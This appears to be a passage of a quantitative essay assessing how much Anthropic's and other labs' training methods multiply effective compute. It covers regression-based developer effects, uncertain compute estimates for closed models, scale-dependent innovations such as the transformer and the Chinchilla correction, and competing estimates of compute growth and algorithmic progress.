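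The researchers conclude that scale drives the frontier, and that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without more compute than its rivals. If they are right, Anthropic could have excellent methods and still have moved the frontier only slightly, because a multiplier of 2 or even 10 is small beside a 5,000-fold increase in compute. Its secret methods would mostly let it use less compute to train models at levels of capability that someone had already reached.

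The compute needed for a 15% score fell 50-fold among major developers, equivalent to 33 months of compute growth. Company methods and shared progress contributed about equally to that fall. With smaller developers included, the fall is close to 8,000-fold. Both figures make the small models look more efficient than they are. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and then training it on that model's outputs, and its 10^21.4 FLOP excludes the compute used to train the original.

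A lab's contribution can be substantial in absolute terms even if compute accounts for a large share of the total improvement. A 2.2× advantage is worth almost seven months whether compute grew tenfold or 5,000-fold over the same period. Calculating how many months a lab's methods saved therefore requires the multiplier rather than compute's share.

The headline claim that compute explains 80–90% of frontier performance is less well supported than the results in the table. It rests on compute's share of each model's level of performance, 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5, not its share of the change between the two. Calculating a share of a level requires a zero point for compute. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if the zero point is about 10^18 FLOP, the compute used to train a tiny model. If it is 10^22 FLOP, they give about 52% and 81%.

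### Anthropic's figure

The paper plots a factor for each developer but doesn't discuss Anthropic's, so the estimate here is calculated from the published coefficients. Anthropic's developer effect is 0.740, with a standard error of 0.663. Dividing the effect by the slope gives 0.740 / 0.789 = 0.938, and 10^0.938 is about 8.7. Anthropic therefore appears to get about 8.7 times as much from its compute as a small developer does, which is equivalent to 18 months.

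The 95% range for the effect is 0.740 ± 1.96 × 0.663, or −0.56 to 2.04. With the slope held at 0.789, the multiplier could be between 0.2× and 385×. Replacing the small developers with a major rival changes the central estimate almost as much.

| Anthropic compared with | Multiplier | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Small developers, central estimate | 8.7× | 18 |
| Small developers, low end of the 95% range | 0.2× | −14 |
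| Small developers, high end of the 95% range | 385× | 51 |
| DeepSeek | 3.8× | 11 |
| Meta | 1.8× | 5 |
| Google | 1.4× | 3 |
| OpenAI | 0.8× | −2 |
| Microsoft | 0.14× | −17 |

A negative number means Anthropic would need more compute than the other developer to reach the same score. On these figures, someone could describe Anthropic as a year and a half ahead, level with its closest competitor, or 17 months behind Microsoft, depending only on the baseline.

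The small developers are a particularly strange baseline. On the leaderboard, 770 models derive from only 211 base models, and the researchers assigned each derived model the training token count of its base. Many of the small developers' models are therefore probably modified copies of models from Meta, Alibaba or another large company, so Anthropic's 8.7× is partly a comparison of Claude with altered versions of other companies' base models.

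The error is so large mainly because Anthropic has no small models in the data. Neither do OpenAI and xAI, and the standard errors for all three lie between 0.66 and 0.75, against 0.09 for Microsoft. Comparing Claude with the small developers means extending the regression's slope across several orders of magnitude of compute. The slope's standard error of 0.192 grows to 0.67 over three and a half orders of magnitude, which is almost exactly Anthropic's standard error.

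Even so, the range is probably too narrow. The researchers group each developer's models together when they calculate errors, and a developer effect fits the average of its own group exactly, so the range leaves out most of the chance variation in which models a lab released. Anthropic had few models in the sample. A developer usually needed more than three to get a separate effect, but the researchers included Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI under another rule for well-known labs.

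The comparison with OpenAI is probably more reliable than the others. Both companies' models used a lot of compute, so an error in the slope would shift their effects in the same direction and mostly cancel out when they are compared. The paper doesn't give the figures needed to calculate a range for the difference. But if the 0.8× is roughly right, Anthropic's methods gave it no measurable advantage over its main rival on this test before April 2025.

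### The compute figures for closed models

This depends on knowing how much compute went into each model, which the companies with the best models don't publish. For 16 closed models, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, a website run by the analyst Alan D. Thompson. They acknowledge these figures are very uncertain but include them because frontier models would otherwise be missing.

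Thompson (2026) infers the size of a closed model from its price, its benchmark scores, the chips its developer had available, comparisons with open models, and private or public hints. He gives his estimates a margin of error of about a factor of two. He put Grok-3 at 3 trillion parameters in February 2025, and the head of xAI confirmed that number in November. He lists GPT-4o at 200 billion, but a method that Bojie Li of Pine AI published in 2026, based on how many facts a model can recall, gives about 720 billion. Thompson points out that this method measures knowledge and not size directly.

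An error in a model's estimated size can affect the compute estimate twice. Thompson starts his estimate of training tokens by multiplying the size by a typical ratio of tokens to parameters, and then adjusts it. Before any adjustment, doubling the size estimate also doubles the token estimate and quadruples the compute estimate, which would lower the lab's multiplier by a factor of four, or 12 months. If the compute figures for Claude were ten times too high, Anthropic's multiplier would be 87× instead of 8.7×, with the slope held fixed.

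The regression is also somewhat circular, because MMLU-Pro is one of the benchmarks Thompson uses to judge model size. To the extent that he infers compute from a score, regressing the score on compute recovers the relationship he assumed between them, and an unusually efficient lab looks like an ordinary lab with a bigger model.

Epoch AI has the same problem with many of its own estimates. It puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 60 times less than the figure in the regression, but it inferred this from benchmark scores. On models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch had better evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because Anthropic had said that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. That suggests between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

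An estimate from hardware is a more independent check on GPT-4.5's training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, those ranges give 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 7 to 32 times less than the 10^27.6 in the regression. Even 100,000 chips running at full speed for 165 days would reach only 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP.

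With the hardware figures and the same slope, compute explains between 1.7 and 2.3 points of the 2.5-point rise in log-odds from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, rather than all of it. Compute is still the largest cause, and most of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency disappears. Llama 2 70B is also a questionable starting point, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier, in March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 26 times as much training compute. The 5,000-fold increase is therefore the ratio between an overestimate of the compute used for the largest model of early 2025 and the compute used for a mid-sized model of 2023.

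Part of the overestimate may come from mixture-of-experts models. Their training compute depends on the parameters active for each token, but the *Models Table* on Thompson's site lists total parameters. GPT-4, for example, was roughly known to have more than a trillion parameters, about 200 billion of them active, according to Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*. Using the total would overstate its compute at least fivefold.

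### The check without those estimates

Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 closed models and found the same broad pattern in the remaining 793. This resolves much of the concern about their general findings, but not about any findings for Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of its models, so the check almost certainly excludes every Claude model.

The result without GPT-4.5 is also less reassuring about the frontier than it first appears. The top model is then DeepSeek-V3, which scores 73.2%, and the researchers attribute 1.5 points of its lead over Llama 2 70B to compute. They give the total lead as 2.5 points, but that figure seems to be left over from the GPT-4.5 comparison, since the two models' scores imply about 1.8. Compute would then explain about four-fifths of the lead.

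DeepSeek-V3's training compute has been estimated at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the 6ND rule gives for all of its roughly 685 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. But DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that activates only about 37 billion parameters per token, and using that number gives 10^24.5 FLOP, about 18 times less. The 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported support the lower figure, because even at full speed the chips could not have performed much more than 2 × 10^25 operations in that time.

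With the lower figure and the same slope, compute explains only about 0.5 of the 1.8 points. Better methods, shared or private, would account for nearly three-quarters of the gain. This calculation is rough because correcting every mixture-of-experts model would also change the slope. It still suggests that DeepSeek's multiplier of 2.3×, the lowest of any major developer, is too low, and that the claim that compute drives the frontier depends heavily on which model represents the frontier.

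### Reasoning models

Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, from the regression because these models use a lot of computation while answering, which the data doesn't record. When they put the ten back in, the Shapley shares stayed the same. With them included, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

The omission matters more now than it did when the sample ended in March 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers had typically spent about 100 times more compute on pretraining than on later training. Reasoning methods then cut the pretraining needed to about a tenth, in line with Ho and Berg's estimate. In Epoch AI's example, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training would need $20 million and $2 million.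 OpenAI applied these methods to a smaller model, and GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks with less training compute.

Epoch AI also found that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold each year. The models trained with the most compute were often not the best. These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that the performance of leading models depends almost entirely on training compute, although part of the improvement came from models thinking longer when they answer.

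The choice of test has a similar effect. MMLU-Pro rewards broad knowledge, which large models have a lot of. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the smaller Claude Sonnet model of the time. A regression on coding scores might have given Anthropic a much higher developer effect, but it would have had the same problem with the compute figures.

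### One effect for every date and size

Mertens and colleagues give each developer a single effect for the whole period. These effects barely changed when they replaced their three time windows with quarters, and then with a smooth monthly trend. Changing the shape of the curve that links scores to compute also made little difference, and neither did giving IBM, Mistral or Tencent their own effects. These checks make it unlikely that a lab looks efficient merely because it released its models late in a window.

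The company effects don't show whether a lab improved relative to its rivals. The researchers had too few models per company to test this, and any such change is counted in the model effects. More recent evidence casts doubt on the assumption that a company's effect is constant. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that progress at OpenAI and Anthropic sped up at different times. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, OpenAI's best models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that both changes reflect large-scale reasoning training, which Anthropic adopted later. The data is sparse, but if this is right, an Anthropic effect estimated from models released before April 2025 misses the company's main acceleration.

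A developer effect also has to be the same for small and large models, and the paper's own results give reason to doubt that it is. The slope is 1.096 for the smaller half of the major developers' models and 0.467 for the larger half, though labs choose how much compute to give each model, which may bias both numbers. Among the larger models, Anthropic's multiplier relative to OpenAI is about 0.6×, which puts Anthropic five months behind, compared with two months in the full sample.

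The comparison with Nvidia changes far more. In the full sample, Nvidia gets about seven times as much from its compute as Anthropic does. Among the larger models alone, Anthropic comes out about 390,000 times more efficient, a lead of nine years. No difference in training methods could plausibly be that large. The figure comes from dividing by a very flat slope and from the low scores of the large Nvidia models that happen to be in the sample.

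## The view that no innovation has a single multiplier

A compute multiplier stays the same at every scale only if the old and new methods have parallel curves. If the new method's curve is steeper, its advantage grows with training compute, so a multiplier measured on small models is too low for large ones, and it is too high if the curve is flatter. Methods whose multiplier changes with scale are called scale-dependent innovations, and there is some evidence that they account for most of the efficiency language models have gained since 2012.

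### Two lines with different slopes

Suppose a model trained with the old method and 10^20 FLOP scores 20 on some measure of capability, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. A new method with the same slope that scores 3 points higher has a multiplier of 10^(3/10), or about 2, at every scale.

Suppose a new method also scores 20 at 10^20 FLOP but gains 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute. It scores 44 at 10^22 FLOP. The old method needs 10^22.4 FLOP to reach that score, so the multiplier at that point is 10^0.4, or about 2.5. The figures in months below again assume that compute grows 4.1-fold a year.

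| Compute used with the new method | Score | Compute the old method needs | Multiplier | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 8 | 10^18.8 | 0.6× | −4 |
| 10^20 | 20 | 10^20 | 1× | 0 |
| 10^22 | 44 | 10^22.4 | 2.5× | 8 |
| 10^24 | 68 | 10^24.8 | 6.3× | 16 |
| 10^25 | 80 | 10^26 | 10× | 20 |

If the lines have slopes k_old and k_new and cross at compute C₀, the multiplier at compute C is

M(C) = (C / C₀)^(k_new/k_old − 1)

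The exponent is 0.2, so the multiplier grows by a factor of about 1.6 with each tenfold increase in compute. A researcher who tested the method at 10^19 FLOP would conclude that it did harm, and one who tested it at 10^20 FLOP would see no effect.

The multiplier at a given scale also depends on which method's compute defines that scale. The table uses the new method's compute, which gives a multiplier of 6.3× at 10^24 FLOP. If the old method uses 10^24 FLOP instead, it scores 60, and the new method reaches 60 with 4.6 times less compute, so the multiplier is 4.6×. The two multipliers are equal if the lines are parallel.

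### The transformer's growing advantage

Gundlach and colleagues looked for differences in slope by training LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same web text. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. They tuned the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) separately for each design. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the runs used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17. Gundlach and colleagues then subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from each loss and fitted a power law to the best results.

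The transformer's curve was clearly steeper. In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, its multiplier over the LSTM was 6.3× at about 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10^16. A revision in November 2026 raised these to 7.9× and 29×. The fitted exponents are 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, and their ratio is k_new/k_old in the formula above. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4, equivalent to almost eight months. One likely reason for the steeper curve is that transformers make better use of long stretches of text.

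Later improvements to the transformer had much less effect on the slope. The researchers built a "retro" version with four of them undone, including the newer ways of encoding word positions and rescaling signals, and its exponent was 0.089. They treat such improvements as having roughly constant multipliers. But if the small difference in exponent held from 10^16 to 10^22 FLOP, the gain from these improvements would almost double over that range, so their multipliers may vary more than "roughly constant" suggests.

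### The Chinchilla correction

The other large change was in how to divide compute between a bigger network and more text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* had recommended putting most of any increase in compute into the network. With ten times the compute, its rule makes the network about 5.4 times larger and the text 1.9 times longer. In 2022, DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla showed that both should grow by the same factor, which is about 3.2 for that increase.

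Gundlach and colleagues calculated the value of this correction from DeepMind's published loss formula, without training any models. The two rules almost agree at around 5 × 10^18 FLOP and differ more as compute grows. Their equation gives a multiplier of about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22, 9.4× at 2 × 10^23 and 46× at 10^25. In months, the gain rises from less than two to almost 33. The last figure assumes that developers would have followed the old rule to that scale without noticing the rapidly growing waste, which seems unlikely.

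*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction took until 2022 because the error made little difference until training runs became huge, and because exposing it required a series of expensive runs. This explanation is plausible, and a multiplier of 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP is consistent with it.

The researchers estimated the total gain by extending the curves to the compute of notable models and adding smaller gains from their own tests and other papers.

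| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the estimate | 2 × 10^23 FLOP (2025) | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP (2023) |
| LSTM to transformer | 846× | 352× |
| Chinchilla correction | Nearly 10× | 3.7× |
| All changes | 21,400× | 3,360× |
| Share from the two large changes | 91% | 88% |

The percentages are shares of the logarithm of the gain, so they are also shares of the months. In the revised version, the transformer accounts for 50 of the 69 months and the Chinchilla correction for 11. MIT FutureTech, the group that produced the paper, also gives the 91% figure in its summary. Much of the fall in the total comes from stopping at 2023, but the first version put the 2023 gain at 6,930×, so the revision also halved the estimate for that year.

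### One series of models, two rates of progress

Gundlach and colleagues imagine that developers invent nothing new and train a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year. The multiplier for these models rises by about 63% a year when they are measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2× when the same models are measured against an ordinary transformer.

The rise is real in the sense that an LSTM developer would fall further behind each year, but it would be misleading to call it a stream of new ideas. The effect could be large for a single lab. A company that began in 2021 with a standard transformer and only scaled it up for five years would gain about 11.5×, or 21 months, against the LSTM, and nothing against the transformer it started with. To measure what Anthropic's researchers have added since the company was founded in 2021, the baseline should be a transformer from that year,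 and both methods should be compared at the same compute.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, holds compute fixed instead. Using the paper's first version, it calculates that the innovations behind the 21,400× gain would have delivered 155× if training had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The 155× gain is equivalent to 43 months of progress and the full gain to 85, so about half of the measured progress in months depended on larger training runs.

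Some policy proposals would cap the size of training runs and also restrict research, for fear that better algorithms would make the cap useless. Forethought argues that if most gains need scale, the cap alone would work for longer, so there would be less need to restrict research. Slowing algorithmic progress while letting compute grow would be harder than it looks, because larger experiments make good methods easier to spot. The notes leave open what follows for an "intelligence explosion" driven by software alone. Past progress at fixed compute now looks slower, but a larger scale may make it possible to find methods that nobody can find today.

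### The inventor or whoever pays for scale

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and the Chinchilla result came from DeepMind, which Google had owned for eight years by then. Anthropic invented neither, though Amodei and several other future founders of Anthropic co-wrote the paper that proposed the rule Chinchilla replaced. Every lab that trains a larger model gets more out of both innovations, so it is hard to say which lab to credit with the gain.

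The argument for crediting the inventor with the multiplier's growth is that the steeper slope comes from the method. A lab that scales up already gets credit for its spending, because a larger run raises its effective compute whatever the multiplier. Crediting that lab with the multiplier's growth as well would leave some inventors with no credit. In the two-line example, the new method's multiplier was exactly 1× at 10^20 FLOP. An inventor working at that scale would get no credit if later gains went to whoever paid for them, even though the method eventually cut the compute needed by 90%.

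On the other hand, the gain doesn't exist until someone trains the larger model, and the inventor may have done no further work. Scale also makes the invention easier to find. Forethought imagines a world that reached 2026 without the transformer. A bad implementation would be perhaps 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but researchers could hardly miss even that. Delay also makes a discovery look more valuable. A method that is worth 3× today could be worth 100× if someone found it later and used it with far more compute. If credit depended on the multiplier at the time of discovery, the late finder would get more than the early one, which seems backwards.

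A Shapley value is one way to divide the gain between the inventor and whoever paid for the compute. In the example, going from the old method at 10^20 FLOP to the new one at 10^25 raises the score by 60 points. The invention adds nothing if it comes before the scaling and 10 points if it comes after. Averaging the two orders credits the inventor with 5 points and the payer with 55. With the old method, about ten months of compute growth would also add 5 points.

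The disputed part of the transformer's multiplier is smaller than the total suggests. In the revised paper, the multiplier over the LSTM was already about 77×, or 37 months, at 2017 compute, and it reached 352×, or 50 months, by 2023. Only the credit for the 13-month difference is in dispute, between Google and the labs that scaled up. Anthropic would at most share that credit with every other lab that trained larger models, and the gain would cancel out in any comparison with a rival that used the same method and compute.

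### How far the evidence reaches

The main weakness of the 3,360× estimate is that it extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude short of the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP used for the revised estimate. Epoch AI points out that the slope difference could itself depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction. When the curves have to match the measured results at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranges from 485× to 35,860×, or from 53 to 89 months. Without that restriction, it ranges from 17× to 2.16 million×. The two large changes still account for most of the progress across these ranges, so the broad conclusion is more robust than the total.

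The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but the team that ran the comparison found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. A single setting can matter a lot. Switching off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, cut the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's fitted curve, that equals the gain from about eight times as much compute, which matches the transformer's entire measured advantage on the smallest models. The team made this correction, but another like it, especially one that helped large LSTMs more than small ones, would greatly shrink the extrapolated gain.

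The paper may instead understate how much the gain from mixture-of-experts depends on scale. It assigns a constant 2×, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain rises with compute, one putting it at 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other at 20× at 10^20. A commenter on the forum post *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reads another study as showing a gain of 3× when an eighth of the network is active and 6× when a thirty-second is. The commenter adds that these models need more text per active parameter, so training both designs on the same amount of text underestimates the gain. If the gain does rise with compute, scale-dependent innovations explain even more than the paper allows, and the zero growth rate in the earlier example is also wrong.

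The experiments also left out changes in training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) tests these by crossing model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. On a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks at 10^19 FLOP, better data was worth 12.0× (21 months) and better recipes 3.7× (11 months). The combined gain works out to about 15×, far below the 44× that multiplying the two would give.

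Those data gains may fall with scale. A small network has limited capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can absorb more of everything, and strict filtering eventually forces it to train repeatedly on the same text. A study that Forethought cites found that, with enough compute, it was best not to filter at all. The post on data also argues that the recipes' main contribution was to make very large runs possible by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. If the old method breaks down or stops improving, no amount of compute lets it catch up, so the multiplier is undefined.

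Less is known about post-training. Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there is nothing to reward, and small models seem to stop improving sooner. Forethought thinks it rather likely that the gains from these methods depend strongly on scale, but it finds no conclusive evidence. Epoch AI similarly suspects that reasoning training would have done little for a model like GPT-2. It also notes that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than steeper scaling slopes do.

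Data from released models can't yet show whether an innovation's multiplier changes with compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress by assuming that new methods raise the line relating capability to the logarithm of training compute without changing its slope. The paper considers the possibility that the slope changes too, but there were too few frontier models at widely different amounts of compute to test it.

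### Stating the scale and the baseline

A multiplier is still meaningful if whoever reports it states the baseline and the scale. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) define their multiplier against a standard transformer at a given loss, or at the compute the standard transformer would need to reach that loss. Their most effective method starts training with a shallow network and adds layers partway through, on the theory that networks learn simple patterns first and need depth later.

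This method's multiplier was 1.55× at 10^20 FLOP. The researchers then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times more compute than any run used in the fit. Its loss matched the predicted curve, with a multiplier of 1.8× at 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. They project 2.7× at 10^25 FLOP, a rise from about four months to eight, which anyone can check by training a larger model. This result is better tested than the LSTM comparison, although the projection still goes almost four orders of magnitude beyond the largest run.

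For one lab over a short period, an innovation's multiplier may change too little with scale to matter. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the largest runs grow 17-fold in two years. Over that range, Chen and colleagues' projection implies that the multiplier rises by about 13%, equivalent to one month of compute growth. A difference in slope as large as the one between the LSTM and the transformer would triple the multiplier, equivalent to nine months of growth. Gundlach and colleagues found only two innovations with large scale effects in the period to 2023, so the multipliers of most innovations on a lab's list probably change only modestly with scale. However, a commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* objects that two is a small sample, and the scale effect of a third such innovation is unknown.

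The greater danger is that gains measured in a lab's small tests may not hold in its final training run. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. A method that changes the slope can look worthless in a small test and still help at large scale. If Anthropic published a list of 1.2× gains measured at 10^20 FLOP, an outsider could not tell whether their combined value would be higher or lower in a run of 10^26 FLOP. The list would need at least a second measurement of each method, at a much larger scale.

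## Which growth rate to divide by

Every conversion so far has assumed that training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, which makes a 4× multiplier worth about 12 months. Comparing the multiplier with the field's algorithmic progress is just as reasonable. If algorithms improve 3× a year, a 4× multiplier is worth 15 months. At that rate, compute and algorithms together would deliver a 4× gain in 6.6 months, or in 4.5 months if algorithms instead improve 10× a year. These figures measure different things, and they all depend on growth rates that researchers know only roughly.

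### Growth in training compute

Epoch AI, in figures updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. Its 90% interval is 4× to 6×, so 4.1× is near the bottom. Trends measured over longer periods are slower. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the rate at about 4× a year over the last decade, with roughly 1.5× from cheaper computing and 2.5× from higher spending. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a line through 12 models, from AlexNet in 2012 to the estimated size of the largest runs of 2026, and gets 3.5×. A 4× multiplier equals about 10 months of growth at 5× a year and 13 months at 3.5×, so the choice among these trends matters fairly little.

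It matters more whether the trend describes the models that set the frontier. The 5× trend follows the largest training runs, but for two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models stayed within three times its compute. At that rate of growth, under 1.6× a year, a 4× multiplier would be equal to more than three years of compute growth. Epoch AI cites Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as a model that used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating the best models from other labs.

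The shift to post-training explains much of the gap. Reasoning methods made tripling post-training compute, a small part of the total, at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. A lab could therefore improve its models quickly while its total training compute hardly grew. This can't last, because post-training compute can't keep growing quickly and stay a small part of the total. By one estimate, it grows tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected total training compute to return to its old trend, though perhaps not for long. The 5× figure is an average since 2020, so it could hide a slowdown of a year or two.

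There are also reasons to expect slower growth. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded faster than the world supply, but they can't keep doing so once they hold a large share of it. Training runs have also been getting longer, by about 1.4× a year according to Epoch AI, which thinks that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. Frontier developers would reach that limit around 2027. If runs stop getting longer, growth of 5× a year would fall to about 3.6×, unless developers add chips faster to compensate. Compute would then take 13 months instead of ten to match a 4× multiplier.

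If the question is how long one lab would have had to wait, that lab's own growth rate would be better than the field's. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Chips also give about 49% more performance per dollar each year, so Anthropic's computing capacity may be growing by nearly 6× a year. But Anthropic also uses that capacity to serve customers and run experiments, so its largest training runs could be growing at a very different rate.

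### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure, because researchers usually estimate it as whatever improvement training compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with how economists measure productivity, as the growth left over after counting labour and capital. Any error in the compute figures, or in the assumed effect of compute, ends up in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

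The standard estimate of 3× a year comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. According to the summary in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, which is equivalent to 2.7× a year. The 95% interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months. This corresponds to between 1.8× and 6.4× a year, which is probably the source of the 2× to 6× range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. According to Epoch AI, a later calculation with updated data widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64×.

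*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho and others published in 2025, has a central estimate of 6×. It first places 179 models on one scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks, and then assumes that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). To find k, the researchers used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained several sizes with the same recipe in each generation. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

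The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone gives k = 0.20 and progress of 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 gives k = 0.12 and 20×. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. They also tried fitting one slope to every model with a known training compute, which raised k to 0.22 and cut the rate to 2.7×. They expect this rate to be too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so fitting a single slope counts some of the gain from methods as a gain from compute.

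Their estimate of 20× comes from a regression on compute and release date together. The two rose together, so this regression also has difficulty separating their effects, but it attributes more of the progress to release date. The 10× is the median from a more direct method, which tracked how the least compute used by any model in a narrow band of capability fell over time. Individual bands gave anything from 2× to 400× a year. Comparisons over short periods can be much worse. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million×, over a year.

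Aaron Scher's December 2025 estimates include the highest of the well-known figures. He looked at models released between 2023 and 2025 and took a series of scores on a combined index of benchmarks. For each score, he fitted a line to the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The average across scores was 57× a year, which he rounded to 60×, and the median was 16×. The average is so much higher mainly because one score gave 30,000×, which Epoch AI treats as a dubious outlier. Without it, the average falls to about 25×. For the following year, he expected 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×, a forecast that also takes other research into account.

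Ho's best guess, from early 2026, is 10× a year, which he treats as easy to revise. It is a judgement based on a survey of such estimates, whose ranges together run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. The figure is meant to include post-training, which the published estimates capture only in part because developers rarely reveal how much compute they use for it. Ho also makes a simpler comparison between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3. The two used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the difference works out to between 2× and 5× a year.

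| Estimate | Yearly progress | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 1× to 50× | Slope from three Llama families |
| The same, one slope for all models | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× | Slope from all models with known compute |
| The same, direct comparison | 10× | 2× to 400× | Record lows in compute within a capability band |
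| The same, regression | 20× | 7× to 40× | Compute and date fitted together |
| Scher, median | 16× | 2× to 30,000× | Record lows in compute, 2023–2025 |
| Scher, forecast | 20× | 2× to 200× | Judgement |
| Ho, 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× | Judgement, including post-training |

The ranges aren't directly comparable. Some are statistical intervals, others are the lowest and highest results from a method, and the last two are 80% intervals that express personal uncertainty.

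Lower figures are also common. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, or about 3× to 4× a year. The three measure different things, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The first is from the 2024 study of pretraining. The second is Amodei's guess, which includes some savings from using chips more efficiently. The third is based on the falling price of using open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, so it measures the cost of running a model rather than training it.

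Tadepalli combines four estimates, giving half the weight to the one from prices. The result is equivalent to 2.5× a year, with a range from 1.5× to 7.5×. One of the four is only about 1.09× a year because it excludes innovations whose gains grow with training compute. At that rate the field would need about 16 years to produce a 4× gain. Tadepalli's model takes the efficiency of running AI systems as an input, so his average is not a better estimate of training efficiency than Ho's. But it shows how much the answer depends on which kinds of progress someone includes.

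### Catching up and moving the frontier

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reproduce a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how much compute last year's methods would need to match this year's best model. Nobody trains a model with the old methods at that scale, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller ones.

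Catch-up progress may well be faster. A follower can train on the outputs of a more capable model, and it knows that the capability is possible and perhaps how the first lab achieved it. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute, and Ho suspects that distillation may have helped. Followers might also need fewer experiments. Epoch AI tested this by comparing companies' compute spending on final training runs with their total spending on research compute. The data for the Chinese company MiniMax fit the idea, but the data for its competitor Z.ai didn't. With only three data points, the result was inconclusive.

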